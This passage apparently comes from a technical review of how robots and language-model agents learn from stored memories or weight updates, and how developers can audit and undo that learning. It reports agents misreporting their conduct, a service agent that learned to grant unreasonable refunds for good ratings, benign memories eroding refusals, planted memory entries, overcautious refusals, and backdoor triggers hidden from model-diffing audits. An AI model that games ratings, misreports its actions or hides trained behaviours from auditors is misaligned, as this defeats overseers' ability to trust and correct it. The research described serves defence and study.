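A false claim of success also stops an agent from trying again. In *LEAF*, the agents learned the true result after each attempt. On tasks where the scene could be reset, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time when it kept the history of its earlier attempts, and 62% of the time when it retried without that history. A robot that relied on its own judgment would often have stopped after the first attempt and stored it as a success.

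Agents can misreport their conduct as well as their results. In robot simulations that Anthropic published in December 2026, a model denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs. Developers should therefore base training labels on evidence from outside the agent, such as a simulator check, a force sensor or a person's inspection. The agent's account can still be a useful lead, particularly when the agent mentions an anomaly.

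### Accurate measurements with the wrong labels

A label can be wrong even when every measurement is right, as happened in the harder reaching task that Tu used to follow up the main experiment. The robot had two arms, each with its own target, and Tu wanted to train and test one arm at a time. But the software labelled an attempt a success only if both hands were at their targets at the end, which happened once in 100 attempts.

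When Tu rescored the attempts, he found that at least one arm had reached its target in 46 of them, but 45 of those were labeled "failure". These false failures were in an external store. Fixing them by counting an attempt as a success if either arm reached its target would have created false successes. If the right arm had succeeded and the left had failed, the search could have returned the lesson about the left arm's failure as a lesson from a success.

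Tu instead gave each entry a separate label for each arm and changed a few lines of the search software to read the correct one. This required no retraining, and Tu did it before testing retrieval on this task. The fix was incomplete because the text of a lesson could still refer to either arm.

A related mistake almost trained failed rounds into the model's weights. Nearly every attempt had counted as a failure under the two-arm rule, so nearly all the recordings were in the failure folder, including those in which one arm had moved usefully. The software had to pick out the useful rounds by their new labels. Along with the 511 rounds that belonged in imitation training, it nearly passed on 1,119 from arms that had missed their targets, as good examples. Failed rounds would have made up 69% of the training data. An automatic check on the number of training rows caught the error.

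A better vision-language model would not have prevented either mistake, since the simulator already had the positions of both hands. The labels described two arms, but the training needed labels for one. A kitchen robot's software could make the same error if it labeled an attempt a success because the drawer was open, when the owner wanted the drawer open and undamaged. The row count helped only because Tu had worked out in advance how many rows there should be.

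### The same false success in a store

A wrong verdict also harms an agent with an external memory. If the software saves "a hard pull opens the second drawer" as a success, the robot may retrieve it, pull hard again and save another false success. When a search returns only the five closest entries, repeated false successes could fill all five. With either kind of memory, an agent can also become less safe through experience that a verifier judged correctly.

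A mistake stored in a note affects the robot only when the search returns that note, but if the mistake is trained into the parameters, the robot can repeat the same pull on cupboards and oven doors for which it has no entry. The pull may also persist after someone adds a corrective note, as old habits often did in the phone-app experiments.

False failures also affect stored memories and weights differently. Some useful lessons in Tu's store were wrongly labelled as failures, and they became available as successes once Tu corrected the labels. In a system like PEAM, which also trains on failures, correcting a label after training would not change the weights.

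The choice between retrievable memory and model parameters matters most for hidden failures, because people often discover them late. Suppose the owner finds the bent runner a month after the first hard pull. With retrievable memory, a technician can relabel that pull as a failure, run a better verifier over the other saved recordings and remove any similar mistakes.

If the robot trains on its experience, the technician can correct the same recordings, but the robot will keep pulling hard until someone retrains it. How much work that takes depends on how the developers ran the earlier rounds. Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pre-trained model and train it on all the data collected for the task, which they found useful for preventing drift. With this approach, the next round can start with corrected labels and weights that were never trained on the bad pull. If each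 round had continued from the last one, the developers would have to go back to weights saved before the bad pull and repeat a month's training.

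## Safety changes in agents that accumulate experience

An agent could become less safe even if a perfect verifier kept false successes out of both its memory store and its weights. Suppose a kitchen robot has completed hundreds of harmless jobs and kept notes on how it did them. Someone then asks it to light a candle and shut it in a cupboard. The robot's notes are all accurate, but they only cover how to complete jobs and include nothing about when to refuse.

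Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether such notes make an agent more willing to do harm. Some of the same researchers had emptied and scrambled agents' memories to see whether performance changed. The agents' weights stayed frozen throughout the new study, so it provides the main objection to treating external memory as the safe choice.

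### Harmless memories and harmful instructions

The household tests used SafeAgentBench, in which a language model plans the steps of an agent in a simulated home. Agents first worked through 269 harmless tasks, and their software used the results to create and store reusable sequences of actions, called workflows. The researchers then gave the agents 269 hazardous instructions, with and without the workflows in the input. For the web tests, agents gathered workflows from 812 ordinary website tasks before receiving harmful requests from two other benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and the researchers report that its verdicts agreed closely with human judgments.

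The table shows the percentage of harmful tests in which each agent behaved unsafely, before and after it received the memories.

| Model | Household (SafeAgentBench) | Web (BrowserART) | Web (Agent-SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 → 29.0 | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 → 39.0 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 → 36.4 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 → 28.6 | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 |
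| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 → 27.9 | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 → 29.0 | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 → 21.2 | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 |

All 21 figures rose. In the household tests, GPT-4o went from complying with 57 hazardous instructions to 78, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66 to 98. Some of the other increases, such as Qwen3-8B's 1.8 points in the last column, are small enough individually to be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for the whole table. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

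In a second design, the agents wrote short lessons as they worked, and the researchers retested them at regular intervals. Unsafe behaviour rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on websites, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, more slowly than the early jumps in other runs. Household agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three.

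### The control for input length

Memories make the input longer, and long inputs can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the lessons with extra wording in the standing instructions, keeping the input the same length. Averaged over the five models in this test, compliance with hazardous household instructions was 23.3% at the start, 29.9% with the lessons and 22.7% with the padding. On BrowserART, padding left every model within three points of where it had started.

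The comparison with padded prompts rules out length as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the lessons' content caused the harm, because the padding differed from the lessons in more than content. The example prompts with lessons include a short introduction that asks the agent to discuss whether it wants to use each memory "and then take action". That wording could itself encourage an agent to act, and the published padded prompt doesn't include it. A better control would use unrelated or scrambled lessons under the same introduction, as in the group's other study.

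### Notes about acting

Three paid annotators examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without memories but unsafely with them, and chose one main cause for each.

In the household tests with GPT-4o, 53% of these cases involved a lesson that was harmless where the agent learned it but dangerous in the new setting. For example, one agent had learned to begin a task by activating key items such as lighting. When told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, it cited this lesson and planned to do so. In another 21%, the lesson was a general procedure. One agent, asked to open a cabinet and break a window, retrieved advice to follow a sequence of steps and produced one that ended with breaking the window.

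In the remaining 26% (39% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet), the memories mainly helped the agent write its plan in the required format. Some of those agents may have seemed safe at first only because they couldn't produce a valid plan, so part of the rise in the table reflects greater competence rather than less caution, though the agent carries out the unsafe task in either case.

The researchers conclude that experience from ordinary tasks teaches agents how to proceed but gives them no examples of holding back. This is a problem for the inspection argument, because a technician who opened the store would find advice such as "break complex tasks into smaller steps" and have no reason to delete it. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of memories from innocent interactions, describes the same problem. The agent writes these memories itself, without any attack, so filters that look for malicious content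 miss them. An agent can go wrong when it writes a note broader than what the user said, or later, when it applies a memory, even a raw transcript, to a situation the memory doesn't fit.

The form of the memory also affects safety, but the evidence conflicts on which form is safer. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same harmless experience either as original trajectories or as skills distilled from them. The skills led to more unsafe actions on all three benchmarks, which suggests that condensing experience into instructions removes the conditions under which it applied. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which tested chat agents that remember personal details, found that abstract memories weakened safety least and detailed ones most. The results may differ because the distilled skills told the agent what to do, whereas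 abstract facts about a user don't, but neither study tested this.

### What happens when the store also holds refusals

A robot in use will receive some harmful requests, and its store will fill with records of how it responded. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to that from harmless ones. Unsafe behaviour kept rising when the agents had carried out the harmful tasks. An accurate verifier makes this worse because it correctly records that the agent did as it was told.

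Adding refusals to the store largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the store also contained harmful tasks that the agent had completed. But the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. For example, a kitchen robot with many stored refusals might decline to light a birthday candle. In the household tests, storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks limited unsafe behaviour less than storing refusals alone, but it also reduced useful work less.

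### Training and memory both weaken refusals

Even if external memory can cause this, training might have a worse effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested both external memory and training, though not in robots.

For the training route, the study used models that other researchers had already trained on self-generated work. In Absolute Zero, one model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results, which are checked by running the code. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks matched to its ability. For the memory route, the study used SE-Agent, a coding agent that is a different system from SEAgent. It worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies while its weights stayed fixed.

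| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Absolute Zero, coding model, 7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Training | Absolute Zero, coding model, 14B | Refusals to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Training | Absolute Zero, general model, 7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Training | Absolute Zero, general model, 14B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
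| Training | SEAgent | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Successful malicious requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The table reports refusals to write malicious code for both routes, but the figures don't establish which route reduces refusals more, because the agents started from different models and learned from different experience. SE-Agent ran on a model with 480 billion weights that refused almost everything at first, while the small trained models initially refused less than a third of requests. The table does show that either route can remove a large share of an agent's refusals without anyone supplying harmful examples.

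Shao and colleagues also gave agents hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers. Across 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, no model behaved unsafely without the histories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so this rate measures how easily memory can mislead an agent and is weak evidence of how often that happens in practice.

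### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Safety also seemed to decline at different speeds in the two routes. Shao and colleagues trained two Absolute Zero models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and safety declined gradually. They then let a customer-service agent accumulate memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

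If this pattern is general, developers could catch a decline caused by training with regular tests, but one bad experience in a memory store could change a robot's behavior between tests. The evidence for this contrast is weak, though. The collapse occurred in one scenario with ten test questions, so each answer moved the rate by ten percentage points. The researchers smoothed the curves for the training runs, which would make any sudden drop look more gradual. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, memory produced an early rise followed by a plateau, which matches neither pattern.

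None of the service agent's tests predicted the collapse, but its history was readable, so the researchers could go back afterwards and find the refund.

### Robots trained only on safe examples

Neither study trained a robot's weights. The closest robot evidence comes from *HazardArena*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks. They paired each safe task with a hazardous twin that needs almost the same movements, such as handing a baby a knife instead of a toy.

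In simulation, the robots got better at hazardous tasks as they got better at safe ones, although their training included no hazardous instructions. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless stand-ins for other dangers, the trained VLA completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of hazardous ones. On the handover task, the rates were 89% and 82%.

GPT-4o could already plan hazardous tasks and became more willing to do so. By contrast, a VLA with little training fails at both twins because it can't control the arm well enough, so it looks safe until it becomes skilled. Completion rates can also understate the danger. In simulation, one VLA completed 33% of hazardous tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%, so many of its apparent refusals were failed attempts.

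After an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot backs away from a hazardous task were added, hazardous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks was 47.4%. So training on refusals didn't have the drawback that storing them had in the language-model agents. The failures that remained in simulation were concentrated in twins that looked or sounded alike. The refusal examples also seem to cover the same hazards as the test, so the result doesn't show how the robot would treat an unfamiliar hazard.

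*HazardArena* used prepared demonstrations rather than the robot's own experience, so it doesn't settle whether experience should be stored in weights or in an external store. No published study appears to have compared the safety of the two using the same embodied experience. Tu's work with the reaching arm came closest, but it measured only whether the hand reached its target.

### Entries that someone has tampered with

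People can also plant false entries in an external store, as with the label taped inside the drawer.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, present a way to find such entries after an agent has done something harmful. The software replays the event once for each retrieved entry, leaving that entry out, and records how much the harm falls. It also measures how strongly each entry contradicts similar entries in the store. It rescales both scores and combines them as

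suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

The software deletes the entries with the highest suspicion and repeats the tests.

Tan and colleagues tested this with three language models on question answering and simulated online shopping. Before the audit, the planted entries succeeded in 50% to 83% of attempts. Afterwards, the rate was 0% in five of the six tests and 10% in the sixth, although another table in the paper gives 0% for that test. Deleting the same number of entries at random left rates of 49% to 87%. Using either score alone left rates of 28% to 50%, so the method needs both.

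The audit stopped working when planted entries made up about a quarter of the store. Rates after the audit were between 40% and 87%, in some tests no better than before. With that many planted entries, removing one leaves others with the same advice, and they no longer look out of place. The audit also requires someone to notice the harm and replay it, which is harder with a real drawer than with a simulated shopping session.

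*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gradually reduces the influence of suspicious entries instead of deleting them. The method cut the success of one class of attack by over 95%, including in language-model agents.

Neither method seems likely to help with the harmless memories that made agents less safe. Those entries agree with one another, and almost all push the agent towards acting. For *MemAudit*, a store of such entries would resemble one in which most entries are planted.

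### Switching the memory off

An external store does have one clear advantage, whether its entries are false or merely unhelpful. Developers can disconnect it and test the agent again at once. If C is the share of hazardous instructions that an agent carries out, the effect of the store is

C(θ, M) − C(θ, no memory)

where θ stands for the weights and M for the store. For GPT-4o in the household tests with workflows, that is 29.0 − 21.2 = 7.8 percentage points. The padding test, which also removed the memories, brought the rates back close to their original level.

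For a trained agent, the corresponding difference is

C(θ_now) − C(θ_earlier)

and developers can calculate it only if they saved the earlier weights. Ding and colleagues point out that an edit to the weights leaves no record of the fact it overwrote or how to restore it. An adapter falls in between, since developers can detach it and retest the original model, provided nobody has merged the two. If a robot uses both kinds of memory, disconnecting the store tests only one of them.

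Partial repairs restored less safety than removing the accumulated experience would. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories only as reference material, its rate of refusing to write malicious code rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% without the memories. Extra safety training raised a trained Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

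Switching off the store also removes everything useful in it. Tu's arm did much worse without its buffer. Most owners would rather remove the harmful influence, keep the rest and let the robot go on learning. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on whether such repairs last once an agent starts learning again. A kitchen robot that returns to the same harmless jobs would probably write much the same notes as before.

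## What can be read or traced in trained robot weights

Researchers have built tools that extract some information from trained weights, although Ding and colleagues call parametric memory opaque. Some tools search for recognisable signals inside a running model. Others estimate which training examples led to a behaviour, or compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Most were first developed for language models, and robotics researchers are now adapting them.

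Suppose a kitchen robot pulled a drawer hard enough to bend its runner, and developers then trained that experience into the robot's adapter. The *AgentOdyssey* quizzes showed that a trained agent's answers about what it has learned can be unreliable, so a technician has to examine the model itself.

### Recognisable signals inside a VLA

As a VLA runs, each layer turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that match something a person would recognise, such as an object or a direction.

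Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at single neurons. In one part of each layer, the output is a weighted sum:

output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the input, wᵢ is neuron i's fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that neuron responds to the input. Each wᵢ has the same format as the model's final output, so the researchers could convert it into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. For some neurons, the top words shared a theme, such as slowness or upward movement.

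Researchers held a group of neurons in a robot's control model at a fixed strength, whatever the cameras showed. In a simulator, a robot hand controlled by the vision-language-action model OpenVLA moved about 28% further on average with a "fast" group switched on than with a "slow" group. They also used this method to steer a physical arm.

The weights are not completely opaque. A technician might use neurons associated with slowness to make the robot pull drawers more gently until someone can retrain it. But the robot would do everything else more slowly too, and the technician still wouldn't know what it had learned about drawers. VLAs inherit concepts like slowness from their early training on text and images, but a habit picked up from a few pulls may have no neuron of its own and no word that describes it.

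A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few "features" in a large learned dictionary. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 of these networks on five VLAs and found features for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. Across the five VLAs and a sixth robot model that takes no instructions, they ran over 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation.

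A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as π0.5 plans 50 movement steps at once and has separate activations for each. Researchers compared an autoencoder that handled each step separately with one that worked on the average over all steps. In one test, they replaced the VLA's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and counted how often the robot still succeeded.

| Model | Success with each step kept separate | Success with the steps averaged |
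|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

In π0.5, averaging removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The usual measure of quality, the share of variation in the activations that an autoencoder accounts for, did not reveal this loss. In a related test, the averaged autoencoder for π0.5 accounted for more than 95% of the variation, yet the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. An autoencoder can therefore score well on this measure and still omit information the robot needs to act. The result also depends on how researchers put the averaged values back into the model. OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when Grant and colleagues added them as a correction instead of a replacement.

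A technician can look for the cause of a bad pull by removing one feature at a time, but the results are hard to interpret. Depending on the model, removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features carried the same concept. If the technician removes a "drawer handle" feature and the robot still pulls too hard, the feature may be irrelevant or another one may have taken its place. But at most layers in the parts of π0.5 and GR00T that generate movement, at least 40% of the removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more, so trying to remove the bad pull might disable the arm.

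### Information that the robot doesn't use

A VLA can contain information that has little effect on what it does. Grant and colleagues trained a simple classifier on late-layer activations, and it identified the type of instruction the VLA had received with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a robot will obey an instruction just because the instruction can be detected in its activations.

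Changing the activations and watching the robot gives better evidence. The same researchers recorded a VLA's activations during one task and wrote them over its activations during another. π0.5 then followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with much lower rates for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). A physical arm running π0.5 switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. It never switched when its activations were left alone. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's position in the recording in all 50 attempts.

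They conclude that trained VLAs hold movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. If so, the kitchen robot may have learned to pull hard at a certain place in the room, and a technician who tests it on a drawer elsewhere could miss the habit. But the evidence is weaker than the figures make it seem, because the injection replaced activations in the last two of 18 layers, which comes close to replaying the recorded movement. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position.

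Even a test that changes activations can mislead if a technician only estimates its results. The exact method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another at a single layer and measures how the output changes. It needs a new run for every layer and position, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods on two VLAs. The estimates correlated closely with the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.089). When the researchers reversed directions in the instruction, such as "left" and "right", the estimates had the wrong sign in several layers. A technician who has checked the estimates on one robot therefore cannot assume that they will be accurate on another.

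The researchers with the most experience of these methods have become less ambitious about them. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how language models work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change of direction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

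A tool that turned a vision-language-action (VLA) model's activations into sentences would help a technician, for example by reporting that the robot predicts a drawer will stick. But it would have to put grip angles and forces into words, and Torne and colleagues found that words lose this kind of detail.

These methods can partly show what the drawer robot has learned. They need the model's weights and a way to record and change its activations, which an owner won't have if the manufacturer runs the model on its own servers. They work without training records, so they can't identify which pull taught the robot its habit.

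### Following one example through the weights

Influence functions estimate how the robot would behave if developers had trained it without a particular pull, so that nobody has to retrain it to find out. Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose training has reached weights θ at which no small change would lower it. The slope ∇L(θ) is then zero. The estimate takes three steps:

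1. **Up-weight one example.** Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z; θ).
2. **Follow the change in the weights.** The lowest point moves by some amount Δθ, and the slope there must again be zero. For a small ε, this means that HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(z; θ) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ). H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. Where H is large, the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place.
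3. **Follow the change in behaviour.** Let f measure the behaviour in question, such as the probability of a hard pull. It changes by Δf ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀΔθ = −ε∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).

Removing the example altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The model with a single weight provides a check on the formula. Suppose training has now settled on the average of ten grip positions, nine at 2 cm and a bad one at 8 cm, so the weight is 2.6. With the loss ½(θ − z)², H is 1 and the gradient for the bad pull is 2.6 − 8 = −5.4. The formula predicts that removing the pull would change the weight by −5.4/10 = −0.54, to 2.06. The true value is 2, the average of the other nine.

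The estimate gets worse when many examples share the same fault. If five of the ten pulls had been at 8 cm, the weight would be 5. Adding up the five separate estimates gives a change of −1.5, but removing all five pulls would change the weight by −3. A robot that has repeated a false success for weeks has many examples with the same fault, so influence scores could understate the damage.

The derivation also assumes that the developers trained on all the examples together until the loss stopped falling. A robot that trains on each week's experience in turn doesn't meet this condition, because its final weights depend on the order of the updates.

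### From single movements to task success

An influence function can estimate which training examples made a certain movement more likely, but developers usually care about whether the robot completes its task, such as opening a drawer. Success also depends on the drawer's physics, which nobody can express as a differentiable function of the weights.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, found a way around this for robots that learn by imitation. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of two kinds of factor: the probabilities that the model assigns to its movements, and the probabilities that the world responds as it does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The world's part of the sum doesn't depend on the weights, so it disappears from the gradient. What remains is

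influence of a demonstration on success = average over test runs of (R/T) × S

where R is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and T is the number of steps. S adds up the influence of every step in the demonstration on every movement in the run. A demonstration therefore gains credit for making the movements in successful runs more likely, and loses credit for doing the same in failed ones.

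The researchers tested CUPID by using its scores to choose demonstrations, retraining the robot on them and measuring its success. In one test, a physical arm was trained to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background in the training data. The robot therefore tended to pull horizontally whenever it saw white, even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of white. After the researchers used the scores to remove half of the demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts.

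In another test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle by sliding it or picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. After the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which the cameras couldn't show, the robot still slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations using only the robot's failed attempts, and retraining on the data it selected raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. As in the drawer case, the demonstrations behind the failures had all succeeded when people recorded them.

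Human quality ratings were a poor substitute for CUPID's scores. On simulated tasks, another method selected demonstrations that matched human ratings more closely, but robots trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. The benefit of selecting demonstrations also varied by task, and on one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

CUPID's ranking of demonstrations became stable after 25 to 50 test runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. The computation takes about as much compute as training the robot's model. This was practical for the small models in CUPID's main experiments, but not for a large VLA. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ATHENA* that a direct version for π0, which has 3.3 billion weights, would take about 8,055 GPU-hours for 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks. Their method took 25.7 GPU-hours.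 It compresses each gradient without first writing it out in full and keeps only the main directions of H. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights than π0, so tracing one should take even less compute.

ATHENA's ratings of demonstrations contain information about which ones help. On six physical tasks, π0 succeeded in 102 of 150 trials when trained on the two thirds of demonstrations that ATHENA rated highest, compared with 90 when trained on all the data and 75 when trained on a random two thirds. The difference from training on all the data could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15), but the difference from the random two thirds is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.002). In simulation, discarding the worst-rated half of the data left average success about the same, at 30.3% compared with 29.4%.

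These experiments test the scores by removing dozens or hundreds of demonstrations together, so they don't show that the scores can identify the one demonstration behind an accident. A method could put most harmful demonstrations in the lower half and still be wrong about which was the worst. ATHENA also replaces the probability of a movement under π0, which is hard to compute, with the size of the model's internal response to that movement. This works for sorting data, but it links a demonstration to a movement less closely. Scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable. Before the researchers corrected for this, their ranking kept 115 of 120 demonstrations of picking fruit and only 13 of stacking bowls.

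In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training example affected a model's performance. In the simplest version, they trained many models on random parts of the data, measured how well each one did and fitted a score to every example so that the scores best predicted the results. For larger models, they calculated the scores by differentiating through the training steps, which in principle accounts for the order of the steps. They found that scores for single examples were often noisy, because a model sees each example only a few times and one example rarely changes much. They therefore scored groups of examples, such as short stretches of movement or whole tasks. Noise might be less of a problem in a system like PEAM, which may train on one pair of programs dozens of times.

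All three groups built their tools to choose training data, not to investigate incidents. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures, and the bookshelf test did uncover a cause that an investigator would want to know. But an investigator usually starts with one broken drawer, not 25 labelled test runs, and would find it more useful to know how much each training pull influenced the damaging movement. CUPID computes this as an intermediate step, but the published tests evaluate the final ranking.

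For the drawer robot, attribution could produce a shortlist of pulls that may have caused the habit. The technician could then retrain without those pulls to check whether the habit disappears. Attribution requires the final weights, the training settings and every original trajectory, because it uses the gradient for each recorded observation and movement. It is therefore possible only if the developers kept the trajectories after training.

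CUPID relies on labels of which test runs succeeded, and these can also be wrong. A verifier that accepted the hard pull during training will probably accept it again. R is then 1 instead of −1, and CUPID credits the demonstration that taught the robot to bend runners. Developers who used these scores to clean the training data would keep the hard pull and might discard gentle ones. To catch such errors, someone has to inspect the drawers before calculating the scores.

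### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A technician may need to explain only what the latest training changed, rather than the whole model. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing a model before and after training. With an adapter that hasn't been merged into the model, the difference in the weights is already in a separate file, but the technician still has to work out what it means.

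*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 language models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each trained further on a narrow subject. The researchers ran each model and its original on text unrelated to that subject, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and converted the difference into words. An AI agent that read these words could identify the purpose of the training, and did much better than agents that could only question the models.

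Narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read, but the researchers warn that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker and more scattered ones. An adapter trained only on drawer pulls might resemble their test models, but one trained on a month of cooking, cleaning and tidying probably wouldn't.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied a problem closer to the hidden habit. They trained a language model to behave normally unless its input contained a trigger, and in that case to do something else, such as bring up a certain topic. A robot that opens most drawers properly but damages one type shows a similar pattern, although nobody trained it to do so on purpose. They compared several methods in 12 settings, scoring each by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour.

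The best method used the difference in weights to find the directions in which training had changed each layer's output most. It then estimated what the later layers would do to a signal in each direction and converted the result into a list of words. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. Scoring the list requires knowing the right word in advance, so the score measures how useful the list is, not how often an auditor would notice the problem.

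When training also penalised the model for departing from the original on normal inputs, the hidden behaviour left almost no trace in activations or outputs on ordinary text. Methods that compare these therefore failed, but comparing the weights still worked. Other changes, such as reordering the model's internal units, hid the behaviour only from weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that worked against both kinds of concealment.

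A robot's developers wouldn't try to hide a bad habit, but they might hide one by accident. Replay, which is used to reduce forgetting, also keeps the robot's behaviour in familiar situations close to what it was. This could make a new habit harder to detect by comparing activations in those situations. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A comparison can also raise a false alarm. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same inputs, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had detected that the model recognised the trigger, but the ranking did not show whether the trigger set off anything harmful. Similarly, an adapter trained on gentle pulls at the second drawer would also show changes related to that drawer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of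 interpretability research, also describes the difficulty of telling which features come from the additional training.

None of these studies used a robot model. The closest comparison on robots comes from Häon and colleagues, who examined the VLA π0-FAST before and after training on DROID, a large set of robot recordings. The model outputs movements as codes that share a vocabulary with ordinary words. The researchers counted how often each word or code appeared among the top entries for the model's neurons. Almost all the largest changes were in movement codes, some of which appeared more often after training and others less often. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before.

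The comparison showed that training had changed the robot's repertoire of movements, but not which tasks or episodes had caused the change. The language-model methods work well because they look for behaviour that a word can identify, such as repeatedly bringing up a particular topic. No single word describes pulling 20% too hard on worn runners, and many VLAs generate movements as continuous numbers, with no vocabulary.

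A technician could use model diffing to look for what has changed in the drawer robot since the last inspection. At present it might narrow the search to certain layers or movements, which the technician would then have to test on real drawers. It requires both versions of the weights, and the activation methods also require a set of ordinary scenes to run both versions on. To separate a harmful change from a harmless one, the developers could train a control adapter on the same drawers without the bad pulls. They would again need the original trajectories and would have to know which pulls were bad.

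## Logging, testing and undoing what an agent has learned

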